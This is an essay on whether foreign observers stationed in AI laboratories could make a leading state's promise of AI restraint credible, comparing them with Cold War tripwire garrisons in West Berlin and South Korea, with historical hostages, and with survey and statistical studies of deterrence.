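# Could foreign observers in AI labs work like tripwire troops? The Cold War garrisons, later cases and the AI proposals

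## Tripwires, hostages and the idea of foreign observers in AI labs

A tripwire force is a group of troops too small to stop an attack, which a government stations where an attacker would have to hit it. If an attacker killed some of the troops, the government that sent them would find it politically very hard to stay out of the fight, and that prospect may deter the attack. The standard examples, both from the Cold War, are the Western garrison in West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, and the American troops in South Korea.

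The same idea might apply to artificial intelligence. Suppose the country with the most advanced AI promises the others that it will keep its systems within agreed limits, or that it will not use its lead against them. Suppose also that resident observers work inside its AI laboratories. These are foreign nationals on long postings, with a mandate from a government or an international body to watch and report. Would their presence make the promise harder to break, or could the leading country expel them, do the forbidden work in another building, or ignore them?

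The sending state is the one the soldiers or observers come from, and the host state is the one on whose territory or in whose laboratory they live. Defection means breaking the agreement, secretly or openly, by pushing AI development past the agreed limits or by using a lead in AI against others.

### A promise that is hard to believe

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) described a nuclear version of the problem. A country about to acquire an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon may have good reason to renounce it, because an enemy who expects to be helpless next year has a motive to strike this year. But Schelling added the condition, "if there is any possible way to do so." If the country merely promises never to use the weapon, its enemy has only its word to rely on.

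*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the problem to AI. The United States might develop systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does. Other governments might then expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its preferred outcome without others being able to stop or punish it. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. But a nuclear-armed rival that believes it is possible may attack even if that belief is wrong, so the United States would benefit from a credible promise of restraint.

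A credible promise is hard to make, partly because of what the paper calls the power shift problem. The rival has to judge how the United States would behave after gaining the advantage, and current US conduct is poor evidence of that. A financial penalty that would hurt badly now might matter little to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. An aggressive government could also make the same promise as a restrained one, keep it for years, and break it once it had nothing left to fear. A second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that governments change hands, and officials who sincerely wanted only safety may want more once they can have it.

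That is the hardest case, and the real one is probably milder. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. The rival may also expect to catch up later. Patell and Guest point out that a promise then need only lower the rival's fear below the point at which war looks attractive. The same standard seems right for resident observers, who could be worth having even if a determined government could get around them.

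In his account of promises, Schelling notes that the law gives corporations the "right" to be sued. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. He argues that enforcing a promise requires someone with the power to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. No court can punish great powers that break their promises to each other. In AI it may also be hard to tell whether punishment is due, since an outsider cannot easily see what a laboratory is training. Observers could plausibly help detect violations. The tripwire comparison implies that they could also help bring about punishment, which is much less obvious.

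### How a tripwire works

The sending state stations a small force in a place that an opponent might want to seize. The opponent could not take the place without fighting the force and killing some of the soldiers. Their deaths would put the sending state's leaders under political pressure, and the leaders would respond by going to war in earnest. If the tripwire works, the opponent foresees this and decides not to attack because the place is not worth a war.

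Reputation and revenge supposedly drive the response. A government that lets an enemy kill its soldiers and does nothing invites other enemies to try the same and worries its other allies. The deaths also anger the public, which wants revenge. One motive can be present without the other. Leaders can weigh a loss of reputation coolly against the harm a war would do, and may find a less harmful way to repair it. Public anger is harder to manage, but it arises only if there are victims.

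In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the political scientist Reiter (2025) treats tripwires as one of several ways a state can bind itself. Threatening war on behalf of an ally is easy, but carrying out the threat may be ruinous, and the enemy knows it. So the state acts in advance to make backing down impossible or very damaging. Reiter compares this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

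The vocabulary for this comes largely from the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) separated two kinds of costly signal. A leader who ties hands arranges to incur a cost later, but only if he breaks his word. A leader who sinks costs incurs them now, for example by mobilizing troops, whatever happens afterwards. A sunk cost can show that a government cares about an issue, but it doesn't change the government's incentives in a later crisis, because the money is already spent. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) describes this as the difference between commitment and signalling.

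Leaders usually tie their hands through audience costs, the political damage they suffer, at home or abroad, if they go back on a public commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

A garrison partly sinks costs and partly ties hands. The sending state pays for barracks and wages whether or not war comes, and it exposes its soldiers to an attack that it could not easily ignore. Slantchev argues that military actions in general have both effects, and that theories covering only the spending leave out half of what such actions do. The same distinction applies to observers. Flying fifty scientists to a foreign laboratory and housing them there for years is a sunk cost, and not a large one for a government. Their presence can change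 behaviour at the moment of defection only if it ties somebody's hands.

Reiter argues that governments rarely tie their hands on questions of war because they are terrified of being dragged into the wrong one. They prefer sunk costs, or commitments with an exit. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a signatory stay out of a war. He also thinks adversaries often doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers would set off a drive for revenge. If governments behave this way when they promise to defend allies, a government that sends observers abroad will probably also avoid saying exactly what it would do if the host state expelled them.

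Audience costs may be weak on the host state's side too. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments normally punish a state that cheats in later dealings, but they can do so only if they still have some leverage by then.

### Hostages

A hostage is a person or asset that one party hands over to another, to be harmed or forfeited if the giver breaks its word. Reiter recounts that during the Peloponnesian Wars of the fifth century BCE, Greek belligerents who did not trust each other's oaths exchanged hostages to back a peace agreement, so that a side that broke it would lose its own people.

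Schelling thought that modern governments, used to treating peace as a matter of trust and good faith, could learn from this. In his deliberately extreme example, if every American five-year-old attended kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the old one left, the United States would surely never start a nuclear war against Russia. He then observed that nuclear weapons had produced much the same situation. Each superpower could kill the other's children where they lived, so the "balance of terror" amounted to an exchange of all conceivable hostages.

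The economist Oliver Williamson brought the idea into the study of business. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) contrasts threats with commitments. Threats are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage over a rival, while commitments are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship both sides want. A firm that has made an expensive investment useful only for serving one customer depends on that customer, and a hostage from the customer can make the investment safe.

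Williamson illustrates the choice of a hostage with a king under siege who has two daughters and hands over the uglier one. The legal scholar Parisi (2017) explains that a hostage should be dear to the giver and of little use to the taker. A taker who could use the hostage may prefer to keep it, and so has a reason to provoke or invent a breach. Collateral, such as a mortgaged house, differs from a hostage because it is generally worth about as much to the lender as to the borrower.

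The taker also has to know how much the giver cares about the hostage, which is hard to find out. In Schelling's version of the royal daughter example, the king cannot convince his enemy that he is fond of her. *The Hostage Problem*, by Friedman, retells a real case from twelfth-century England. John Marshal gave King Stephen his second son, William, as security for a bargain, then used the time to bring in supplies and troops for a siege. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could father more. In Friedman's view, Stephen overestimated what the hostage was worth to his father. But Stephen also could not bring himself to kill William, who eventually went home. A hostage fails as security if the giver cares too little or the taker will not carry out the penalty.

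The same people can be both tripwires and hostages. Schelling suggested that the American divisions in Europe were probably best seen as hostages, and that the soldiers' wives and children may have been a more persuasive tripwire than the soldiers. But tripwires and hostages bind in different ways, and the difference matters a good deal for observers in AI labs.

### Whom each arrangement binds

| Arrangement | Who sends the people | Who has them in its power | Whose conduct others fear | Whom it binds |
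|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire force | A state that has promised to defend a place | The attacker, once the attack begins | The attacker's | The sending state, to fight back |
| Hostage | The party making a promise | The party receiving the promise | The giver's | The giver, to keep its word |
| Resident observers | A state that doubts the host state's promise | The host state | The host state's | Unclear |

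Foreign observers in an AI lab would be in the hands of the same state that others fear will break the agreement. Scotland accepted a similar arrangement under the Treaty of Norham in 1209. Its king, William, sent hostages to England, and his daughters Margaret and Isabella went with them to marry sons of King John. The historian Weikert writes in *The Princesses who might have been Hostages* that by 1215 neither marriage had taken place and both women were still in England. In 1220 their brother Alexander was demanding the promised weddings, and the following year Margaret married the English justiciar instead of a prince. The English crown had made the promise and also held the women, so holding them gave it no reason to keep its word.

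If the observers are literally hostages, they restrain the state that sent them, because its people are the ones at risk. That state would think harder before sabotaging the laboratory or bombing the data centre next door. This could be valuable, since much of Patell and Guest's problem is fear of a preventive attack. But it does nothing to stop the host state from breaking the agreement.

The host state would be bound as a hostage-giver only if it put something of its own within its rivals' reach. Schelling imagined two hostile countries moving their governing agencies to a single island, where they would occupy alternate blocks of one city. An exchange of observers would be a modest version of this, since the leading state's own people would be living in its rivals' laboratories. How much that would worry the leading state depends on whether a rival would harm them. King Stephen spared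 his hostage, the young William Marshal, even after the boy's father broke his word, which suggests that a rival might not.

The tripwire comparison has a different weakness. An army cannot capture a city without confronting its garrison, but a company can train a forbidden model at another site or keep the observers out of the room. The host state might break the agreement completely while every foreign scientist remained unharmed and employed at the lab.

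The comparison may still hold if the tripwire is attached to something other than the defection itself. Schelling advised tying threats to visible deeds, even harmless ones, as a law might penalize carrying a weapon because its use is harder to prevent. The sending state would treat expelling its observers or locking them out as the breach, and would threaten to respond to that. The observers would also serve the purpose of another old device on Schelling's list, the deliberate exchange of spies so that each side would receive reports it believed.

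Schelling also saw a way around this. If the only threatened response is a single large punishment, the other side can divide the forbidden act into small steps and take them one at a time. A host state could close one building for security reasons, then let a few visas lapse, then delay a report by a month, without ever doing anything that justifies a crisis. His remedy was a small penalty for each small step, which would require the sending state to pick many minor quarrels with a more powerful country.

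Four questions bear on each of the historical cases, from West Berlin to Greenland, and on the AI proposals.

- Could the other side remove the people without harming them? Revenge needs victims, and soldiers or scientists who go home unhurt may leave nobody angry enough to act.
- Did the sending state respond? Governments like to keep an exit open, and many have said less than they seemed to say.
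- Could its response still hurt? By the time the observers are out of the building, the host state's lead may already be too large for sanctions or threats to matter.
- What did the other side want? A garrison tends to get the credit for every year without an attack, including the years in which nobody was planning one.

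## The Western garrison in West Berlin

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a sector of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone that later became East Germany. The three Western sectors became West Berlin. By the 1960s, West Berlin had around two million residents and a garrison of about 12,000 Western troops, some 7,000 of them American. The main road to West Germany ran through 105 miles of East German territory.

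The garrison could not have held out for long. Egon Bahr, a West Berlin radio commentator who later advised the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, estimated that the defences would last five to seven hours, according to Deutsche Welle's *West Berlin targeted* (2010).

The Western powers' right to keep troops in Berlin came from their occupation of Germany as victors, and the Soviet Union had the same kind of right to its own sector. The Soviet government had never invited the Western troops, so it had no invitation to revoke.

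### Schelling's argument

Schelling's chapter *The Art of Commitment*, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), starts from the problem that a threat to fight for another country's territory is harder to believe than a threat to fight for one's own.

Schelling retells a story in which Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. Someone replied that he would not want to fight over it either. Khrushchev agreed, but said the West would be the one that had to cross a border. Schelling took him to mean that when both sides fear war equally, the side that has to make the first violent move will give way. If Soviet forces had walked into an undefended West Berlin, the West would have had to invade East Germany to get it back. The garrison meant that the Soviet Union would have had to start the shooting to take the city.

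The soldiers could not win, but, as Schelling wrote, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would guarantee that the fighting continued, because they represented the pride, honour and reputation of the United States. They also had no graceful way to yield ground, and West Berlin was so small that the United States could not ignore even a minor encroachment.

Schelling did not claim to know what would follow an attack. The Western powers would presumably try to hold the city, then to push the attackers out, then perhaps to reconquer it, and at some point everyone would lose control of events. The Western powers threatened to start that process. That threat seems easier to believe than a threat to launch nuclear missiles the moment a Soviet tank crossed the line. Schelling also thought that if the Soviet Union scared the United States out of Berlin, the Soviets would stop believing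 American threats elsewhere.

A participant in Cold War crisis games gave some support to this view in an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH. He recalled a strong tradition that American and Soviet troops must never shoot at each other, because that would mean war. The players found it much easier to imagine the Soviet side confronting the Americans with East German troops than with Soviet ones.

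### The blockade of 1948–49

In June 1948 the Soviet Union stopped road, rail and canal traffic between West Germany and the Western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain responded with an airlift. *Blockierte Sieger* (Müller-Toovey, Hansen and colleagues) describes how aircraft supplied a hungry city of more than a million people for months. The Soviet Union gave up the blockade in May 1949.

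Soviet forces tried to cut off the city's supplies but did not attack the garrison or shoot down the transport planes. The Western powers did not send an armed convoy up the autobahn. The historian Matthias Uhl concludes in *Krieg um Berlin?* (2008) that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to risk a global war over the city.

It is hard to say how much the garrison contributed. According to George and Smoke (1974), the blockade itself created the firm American commitment to West Berlin, which grew stronger over the following decade. If so, American troops were in Berlin before their government had fully decided what it would do to protect them, and a Soviet leader in early 1948 could reasonably have doubted that the United States would fight. Leaving became much more humiliating after the airlift.

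### Khrushchev's ultimatum and the Wall

On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to end their occupation and let West Berlin become a demilitarized "free city". Otherwise he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and hand it control of the access routes. If the West then tried to force its way through, the Soviet Union would fight. *New Evidence on the Berlin Crisis 1958-1962* reports that Polish leaders were worried about where this might lead, and that he assured them the West would not risk a war now that the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and could hit the United States.

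Khrushchev let the deadline pass in May 1959 without acting. Uhl finds that Khrushchev's military preparations had consisted mainly of sending one brigade with nuclear missiles to East Germany, while the United States and its allies were quietly massing troops.

The pressure on Western access to Berlin continued. Carter's *The U. S. Military Response to the 1960 - 1962 Berlin Crisis* describes Soviet and East German soldiers harassing American vehicles and troop trains, and Soviet fighters buzzing Allied aircraft. In May 1960, fighters forced down an American transport plane that had strayed off course, and the Soviets released the plane and crew a few days later. Nobody died, and the incident raised tension without forcing a response.

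East Germany's most urgent problem was that its people were leaving. Well over three million had fled west since 1945, more than half through West Berlin, and more than 30,000 left in July 1961 alone. Khrushchev had renewed his threat to sign a treaty when he met President Kennedy in Vienna that June. *The Berlin Crisis, Ukraine, and the 5 Percent Problem* (Radchenko 2021) recounts that shortly before the meeting he told his colleagues the chance of avoiding war was better than 95 percent. But he complained that American decisions had no logic and that one could not rely on them.

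At that stage Khrushchev was considering an air blockade, and even shooting down Western planes. Then in July the KGB, the Soviet security service, stole key papers from Live Oak, the secret Allied staff that planned for a Berlin emergency. The Allies were thinking of sending armed escorts with their transport planes and destroying anti-aircraft positions inside East Germany. In Uhl's account, learning this persuaded Khrushchev to drop the air blockade, because he could not rule out unintended escalation to nuclear war. He decided to seal off West Berlin instead.

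East German police and workers began putting up barbed wire before dawn on 13 August 1961, a metre or two inside their own side of the border with West Berlin. Officers in the American garrison drew up a plan to pull the barrier down with bulldozers, but their commander, Brigadier General Frederick Hartel, overruled them. He said his troops would have had to cross into East Berlin, which would have made them the aggressors.

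Schelling explained the weak Western response by the terms of the commitment. Western troops occupied West Berlin, so the promise to defend it was inescapable. The promise to protect the whole city was vague enough that the Western powers could read it as not requiring force, and the Soviet Union probably expected them to. It had also been using Steinstücken, a small enclave outside the city limits, to test how far the promise to defend West Berlin extended.

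So Khrushchev and the East German leaders stopped the refugees without touching any Western soldiers. This is the closest parallel in Berlin to the worry that an AI company could do forbidden work in another building and leave its foreign observers undisturbed.

Kennedy then sent a reinforced battle group down the autobahn to join the garrison. His defence secretary and senior generals had reservations, since the move would weaken the defence of West Germany and add little to that of Berlin. Kennedy said his reasons were political, psychological and to do with morale. Under the plan Carter describes, the column would halt and defend itself if it met a superior force, but its commander could disengage if he thought the enemy was about to cut him off.

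In October, East German guards demanded identity papers from an American diplomat. American and Soviet tanks then faced each other with live ammunition for more than sixteen hours at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall. Kennedy and Khrushchev secretly agreed to pull back, and the Soviet tanks left first. Early in 1962 Soviet planes disrupted the Western air corridors for several weeks and nearly collided with a British aircraft. The disruption achieved nothing either, and Khrushchev conceded to the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, that the Wall was the most they could have got.

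### Did anyone plan to take the city?

Reiter and his co-author Paul Poast, who doubt that small garrisons generally deter attacks, object that there may have been no attack to deter. Historians using archives opened after the Cold War have found no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin in 1948, the 1950s or 1961. In the discussions that Reiter and Poast cite, Soviet and East German leaders talked about the refugees, the East German economy, Western recognition of East Germany and closing the access routes, but did not consider an invasion even as a contingency. In the summer of 1961 they debated whether they could deter NATO from reacting to the border closure.

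East Germany planned throughout the 1950s to cut West Berlin off, according to documents edited by Uhl and Wagner and reviewed in the German history journal sehepunkte (2004). A CIA history of the crisis suggests that Western officials did not really expect a seizure by force. They worried more about a determined effort to isolate the city, which they might have to answer by sending troops through from West Germany.

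But the absence of a plan is weak evidence, because Soviet leaders might also have made no plan if the garrison had deterred them. Leaders who are sure that an invasion would mean nuclear war have little reason to discuss one. The Soviet leaders' reasons for rejecting the options they did discuss are more useful evidence. Khrushchev apparently gave up the air blockade because he feared escalation, and Radchenko argues that he chose the Wall rather than test his 95 percent estimate. Taking West Berlin would also have stopped the refugees. If Soviet leaders never considered it, the risk of war seems the obvious explanation.

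The archives also have gaps. Uhl could not access the files of the Soviet defence ministry or the KGB. In a foreword that the Wilson Center published in English, Germany's defence minister acknowledged that many East German army documents were destroyed before reunification.

Uhl also thinks the Soviet leadership at least considered occupying Berlin during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. His evidence is thin, consisting mainly of minutes of a discussion of further steps on "Cuba and Berlin" and of a threat by a KGB officer in Washington to take the city if the United States attacked the missile sites in Cuba.

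The evidence for East German plans is much better, but it concerns later years. The military historian Winfried Heinemann told Deutsche Welle that the plans to overrun West Berlin were quite serious, though the East Germans fully developed them only in the early 1970s. Gedenkbibliothek (1995), a Berlin memorial library's report of a talk by the historian Otto Wenzel, describes yearly staff exercises from 1985 to 1988 in which 32,000 men attacked the 12,000 Allied troops. These plans are weak evidence of what Khrushchev wanted in 1961, since they came later and armies rehearse many wars that their governments do not intend to start. They also somewhat weaken the defence of the garrison given above, because if East German officers could plan an attack in the 1980s with the garrison in place, its presence alone does not explain why nobody has found a plan from 1961.

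An exercise from the time of the crisis suggests that Soviet commanders took the danger of escalation seriously. In the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union and its allies rehearsed a war over Berlin in an exercise called Burja, Russian for "storm". In Uhl's reconstruction of the scenario, the Soviet Union signs its treaty with East Germany and closes the routes to West Berlin. An American division tries to break through along the autobahn, and within a day the two sides are fighting a nuclear war. The planners assumed more than 2,200 nuclear strikes. Soviet doctrine already held that any limited conflict would escalate in this way, so the exercise partly applied existing theory. Still, an officer who had taken part in it would hardly have thought that West Berlin could be taken easily.

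Fear of war probably did hold Khrushchev back, at least from interfering with the air routes by force, but it is less clear how much of that fear came from the 12,000 soldiers. Uhl mainly credits American nuclear superiority. Yet that superiority did not prevent the closing of East Berlin, where the Western powers also claimed rights but had no garrison. This suggests that the garrison's presence in West Berlin mattered, although the comparison is imperfect because Soviet forces had controlled the eastern sector from the beginning.

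### Why the garrison was hard to remove

Khrushchev could not revoke the garrison's legal right to stay in West Berlin, so he tried to end it through a German peace treaty. In the memorandum he gave Kennedy in Vienna, he claimed that the treaty would end Western occupation rights whether or not the United States signed it. The Western powers rejected this claim, and he never signed the treaty. A scientist working in a foreign laboratory on a visa has no comparable right to stay, and the host government can end the arrangement without claiming to have changed international law.

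The access routes were the garrison's weakest point, because Soviet and East German officials could delay a train or close a road without killing anybody. The airlift reduced this weakness by showing that the West could supply the city by air. After that, a complete blockade required shooting at aircraft, and Khrushchev learned from the stolen Live Oak papers that the Allies might shoot back.

Many of the American soldiers lived in the city with their wives and children. The families' presence raised the likely number of victims in an attack. It also made it hard to withdraw quietly, since sending them home would have looked like preparation for war or retreat.

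Finally, the United States could still do terrible damage to the Soviet Union if the tripwire failed. Uhl writes that in the summer of 1961 the Soviet strategic arsenal facing the United States consisted of a handful of long-range missile launchers and about a dozen bombers. The United States could have done more damage after a Soviet first strike than the strike itself could have done.

This did not make an American response certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, warned Kennedy that Western forces in Europe were strong enough only for limited probes toward Berlin. If superior forces turned a probe back, he would have to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. Khrushchev thought a sensible president would accept humiliation, but he was not confident enough to test this.

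## US troops in South Korea and the research on small garrisons

Nobody attacked West Berlin, so it is unknown what the Soviet Union would have done if the garrison had left. Korea comes closer to an experiment because Stalin considered the same invasion twice in just over a year. He rejected it in March 1949, when he believed that as many as 20,000 American troops were in South Korea, but approved it in April 1950, when only a few hundred remained.

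### Stalin's two answers

When Japan surrendered in 1945, Soviet troops occupied the north of Korea and American troops the south. The United States did not intend to keep a large force there, as Fitzgerald (2026) recounts in *There's a history to what Trump's up to regarding troops in Korea*. Two separate states replaced the occupations in 1948. Kim Il Sung in the North and Syngman Rhee in the South each hoped to conquer the other, but Kim could not do it without Soviet support.

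Kim Il Sung raised the idea of invading the South with Stalin in March 1949. Stalin did not object in principle, but first asked how many American troops were in South Korea. Kim said up to 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin turned him down, partly because the Americans would "interfere in case of hostilities". Kim's figure may have been wrong, but Stalin had to rely on it.

American troops were already leaving South Korea. Soviet intelligence reported in May 1949 that Washington and Seoul were negotiating a troop reduction, and in September Moscow asked the North Koreans whether any American troops remained. The North Koreans estimated between 500 and 2,400, and expected American instructors to help direct the South's defence if war came. American officials privately recognized that the withdrawal would leave only a "trip-wire".

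Kim tried again in January 1950, promising to take Seoul within days. Stalin was more receptive, but insisted that the invasion must not carry too great a risk. He gave his approval when Kim visited Moscow in April. Stalin wanted a quick war and told Kim that "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses." Kim assured him that South Koreans would rise against Rhee, and that by the time the Americans were ready, they would face a new government with popular support.

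North Korea invaded on 25 June. Stalin soon received reports that the North Koreans had shot down American bombers, but he did not reconsider. He told his ambassador to press Kim to finish faster, since a quick victory would leave less chance for the United States to intervene.

President Truman still committed air and naval forces within days and ground troops by the end of the month, and more than 30,000 Americans died in the war. Deterrence therefore failed even though the United States was willing to fight. Stalin misjudged how long the conquest would take. The few Americans already in South Korea do not seem to have drawn their country into the war. Truman mainly feared what communist governments would try elsewhere if the invasion succeeded.

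The distinction matters for observers in AI labs. A sending state could sincerely threaten to punish a violation, and later do so, but still fail to prevent it if the host state expected to complete the violation before the punishment came.

In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, Poast and Reiter (2021) use Stalin's two decisions to argue that a sizable force deters and a tripwire does not. The decisions are good evidence that Stalin cared about the number of American troops, but much else changed between them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists won the Chinese civil war that autumn. Tens of thousands of ethnic Korean soldiers who had fought in China joined Kim's army. Stalin had also come to think that a Korean war might help him keep control of the communist world and stop China from competing to lead it. Poast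 and Reiter do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion.

The advisers of 1950 were also a poor example of what Schelling meant. The United States had just withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea and had no treaty to defend it, whereas in West Berlin it had staked its reputation on staying. Removing most of a garrison makes a place easier to conquer, but it also suggests that the sending state cares less about the place, and Stalin could have drawn either conclusion.

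### Acheson's speech

Some historians have blamed the invasion on a speech that US Secretary of State Dean Acheson gave in January 1950. Acheson described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that ran through Japan and the Philippines and seemed to exclude South Korea. On this view, Stalin approved the attack because he decided that the United States would not fight for South Korea, and the number of American troops mattered little.

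The timing fits, since Stalin began to soften later that month. But Acheson also said that the United Nations would resist aggression elsewhere in the Pacific, and press coverage implied that South Korea was inside the perimeter. In internal discussions, Soviet and Chinese officials called the speech "slander" and a "smokescreen" and did not treat it as an honest statement of American policy. The historian Kim Donggil, who worked with these documents, concludes that the speech was not the deciding factor for Stalin.

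Stalin's behaviour after the speech seems the best evidence against this explanation. He still worried that the United States would intervene, and demanded secrecy and speed to forestall it. He would not have needed to hurry if he had been sure that the Americans would stay out.

Still, this rules out only the simplest version of the argument. Stalin may have thought American intervention was possible but less likely than a year earlier, and planned a quick war in case it happened. If so, he probably learned more about American intentions from the troops' departure than from Acheson.

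### Reiter and Poast's argument against tripwires

Reiter and Poast doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers create much pressure for war. They argue that many people do not put national honour first, and that those who do still weigh it against what they would lose by fighting. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. The public was not outraged, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a larger war, and the United States eventually withdrew.

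Leaders also influence how angry the public becomes. The political scientist Rachel Stein found that leaders who want to fight can use the public's desire for revenge to build support, but that this desire does not force a reluctant leader into war at the slightest provocation. A president who wants to stay out can describe the deaths of US troops as a tragedy and a reason to leave.

These examples are somewhat unfair to Schelling. The soldiers in Beirut and Mogadishu were keeping the peace in civil conflicts, not guarding an ally against invasion. The sailors of 1941 are a closer comparison, but many Americans strongly opposed entering the European war. Still, the cases show that the deaths of servicemen are not enough on their own to make a government go to war, and a tripwire seems to need a government that already has other reasons to fight.

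The second part of the argument is that an attacker may accept that the deaths will cause anger and still strike, because it expects to achieve a fait accompli by winning before help arrives. Victory can also give the attacker a position that is easier to defend, such as a mountain range or an island. The defender must then start a long war to reverse the loss. Poast and Reiter argue that Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all wrongly expected democracies to accept such losses.

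Those cases also count against the claim that publics do not care, because American and British voters supported going to war in each one. The threat of a response was real, but it failed to deter the attackers because they either did not believe it or thought they could make the war too damaging to continue.

Reiter and Poast therefore recommend sending enough troops to change the local balance of force. The troops need not be able to win, but they should slow an attacker enough that it can't count on finishing before reinforcements arrive. Germany's plan for war in 1914 depended on crossing Belgium quickly, and its author, Alfred von Schlieffen, wrote in 1912 that this would be very difficult if the English army was there. Britain had no troops in Belgium, and Reiter and Poast argue that a substantial British force could have deterred Germany and perhaps averted the First World War. That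 is a large claim about something that never happened, and Belgium's neutrality would have made the deployment politically difficult.

They also allow for exceptions. Slowing an attacker does not help much if the attacker is prepared to fight for years, as North Vietnam was. Troops in the wrong place do not help either, and an ally strong enough to defend itself may not need them.

Reiter's 2025 book on why governments avoid tying their hands includes a chapter on "Tripwire force deployments." His essay *Untied Hands* (2025) adds that the same caution explains why crises almost never escalate into unintended wars. In a note on the book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch writes that Schelling's ideas about tripwires and tied hands often fail when Reiter compares them with the historical record.

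### What voters say about tripwires

Until recently, nobody had directly tested whether the presence of troops makes the public more willing to fight. Ward and Musgrave (2018) describe such a test on the website Good Authority. They recruited 1,200 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and judged whether the United States should intervene.

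The researchers used a conjoint design, randomly varying 15 characteristics of the scenarios, including the number of American troops in the victim country. Because the other characteristics varied independently of the troops, the average difference in support between scenarios with and without troops estimates the troops' effect.

| Change in the scenario | Compared with | Approximate change in support for intervention (percentage points) |
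|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No US troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No US troops | +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
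| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

Troops affected opinion about as much as a treaty or a United Nations vote did, and far less than the prospect of losing did. A few thousand soldiers had the same effect as tens of thousands, which is mildly encouraging for small garrisons.

The design also holds the odds of success fixed when it varies the troops, but in a real war tens of thousands of soldiers would improve those odds. The odds affected public support much more than the troops did, which suggests that a garrison may raise support more by making victory likely than by putting Americans in danger. This fits Reiter and Poast's advice.

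More importantly, Schelling's argument depends on American troops dying, and the participants did not read that any had died. The troops in these scenarios were in the country and could easily have been drawn into the fighting, but nobody had attacked them.

Two earlier experiments had included deaths. Michael Tomz told American participants that the president had threatened to drive out an invader and then done nothing. Participants disapproved more strongly if they also read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain when participants read that four combat pilots had died. But these studies measured disapproval of a leader who had broken a public promise, which is not quite the same as wanting to go to war.

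Musgrave and Ward tested direct attacks on troops in two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on American troops overseas increased support for escalation only modestly. The answers seemed to reflect a desire for revenge more than concern about the country's reputation.

That finding is discouraging for resident observers, whom a host state could send home unhurt.

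Survey respondents reading about an imaginary country may react differently from people watching the funerals of real soldiers, especially if the president is calling for war. A small shift in opinion could also matter if the public were evenly divided. But Schelling's version of the tripwire requires deaths that make staying out nearly impossible, and the effects in these surveys were far too small for that.

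### What the historical data show

Statistical studies instead test whether allies with American troops face fewer attacks. This is hard to measure because governments tend to send troops to dangerous places, which can make a garrison appear to cause the trouble it was sent to prevent.

In the working paper *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) analyse annual data on American deployments since the Second World War. They found that an ally was more likely to avoid challenges when a larger proportion of American military capabilities was on its own soil. Deterrence failed more often when more of those capabilities were nearby but outside the ally's territory.

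Gartzke and Kagotani explain this by the number of allies that the United States has to protect. Its forces cannot be everywhere, so where it puts them shows which allies matter most to it. A fleet offshore can reach several countries quickly, so an adversary may be unsure which of them it would defend. They compare this to basketball, where a defender can guard one opponent or a zone.

They also distinguish two ways a tripwire might work, by forcing the sending state to fight or by showing that the state already cares enough to fight. Their earlier research supports the second explanation. On this view, a garrison works largely as a sunk cost, and it can be informative even if its soldiers are not doomed. A country that sent its best AI scientists abroad for years might show how seriously it took an agreement, even if nobody expected it to avenge them.

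RAND, an American research organization, reached partly different results. In *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020) compared the locations of different types of forces with records of international disputes. They found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as tank units, stationed near the ally. They found little or no evidence for air and naval forces, perhaps because ships and planes can leave easily.

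Light ground forces inside the ally's borders, the closest thing in the data to a tripwire, were associated with more militarized disputes, though not with more wars. The researchers suggest that such forces may invite probing, or may provoke an adversary without being strong enough to deter it. They also warn that the result depends heavily on Japan. That makes it seem too weak to show that tripwires generally cause disputes.

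One study finds that nearby forces are harmful and the other that some of them help, but the two measure different things. Gartzke and Kagotani look at each ally's share of total American capabilities, while Frederick and colleagues distinguish tanks from infantry, ships and aircraft. Both studies suggest that forces deter better when they are hard to move, which is a reason to doubt the value of a few dozen observers who could easily go home.

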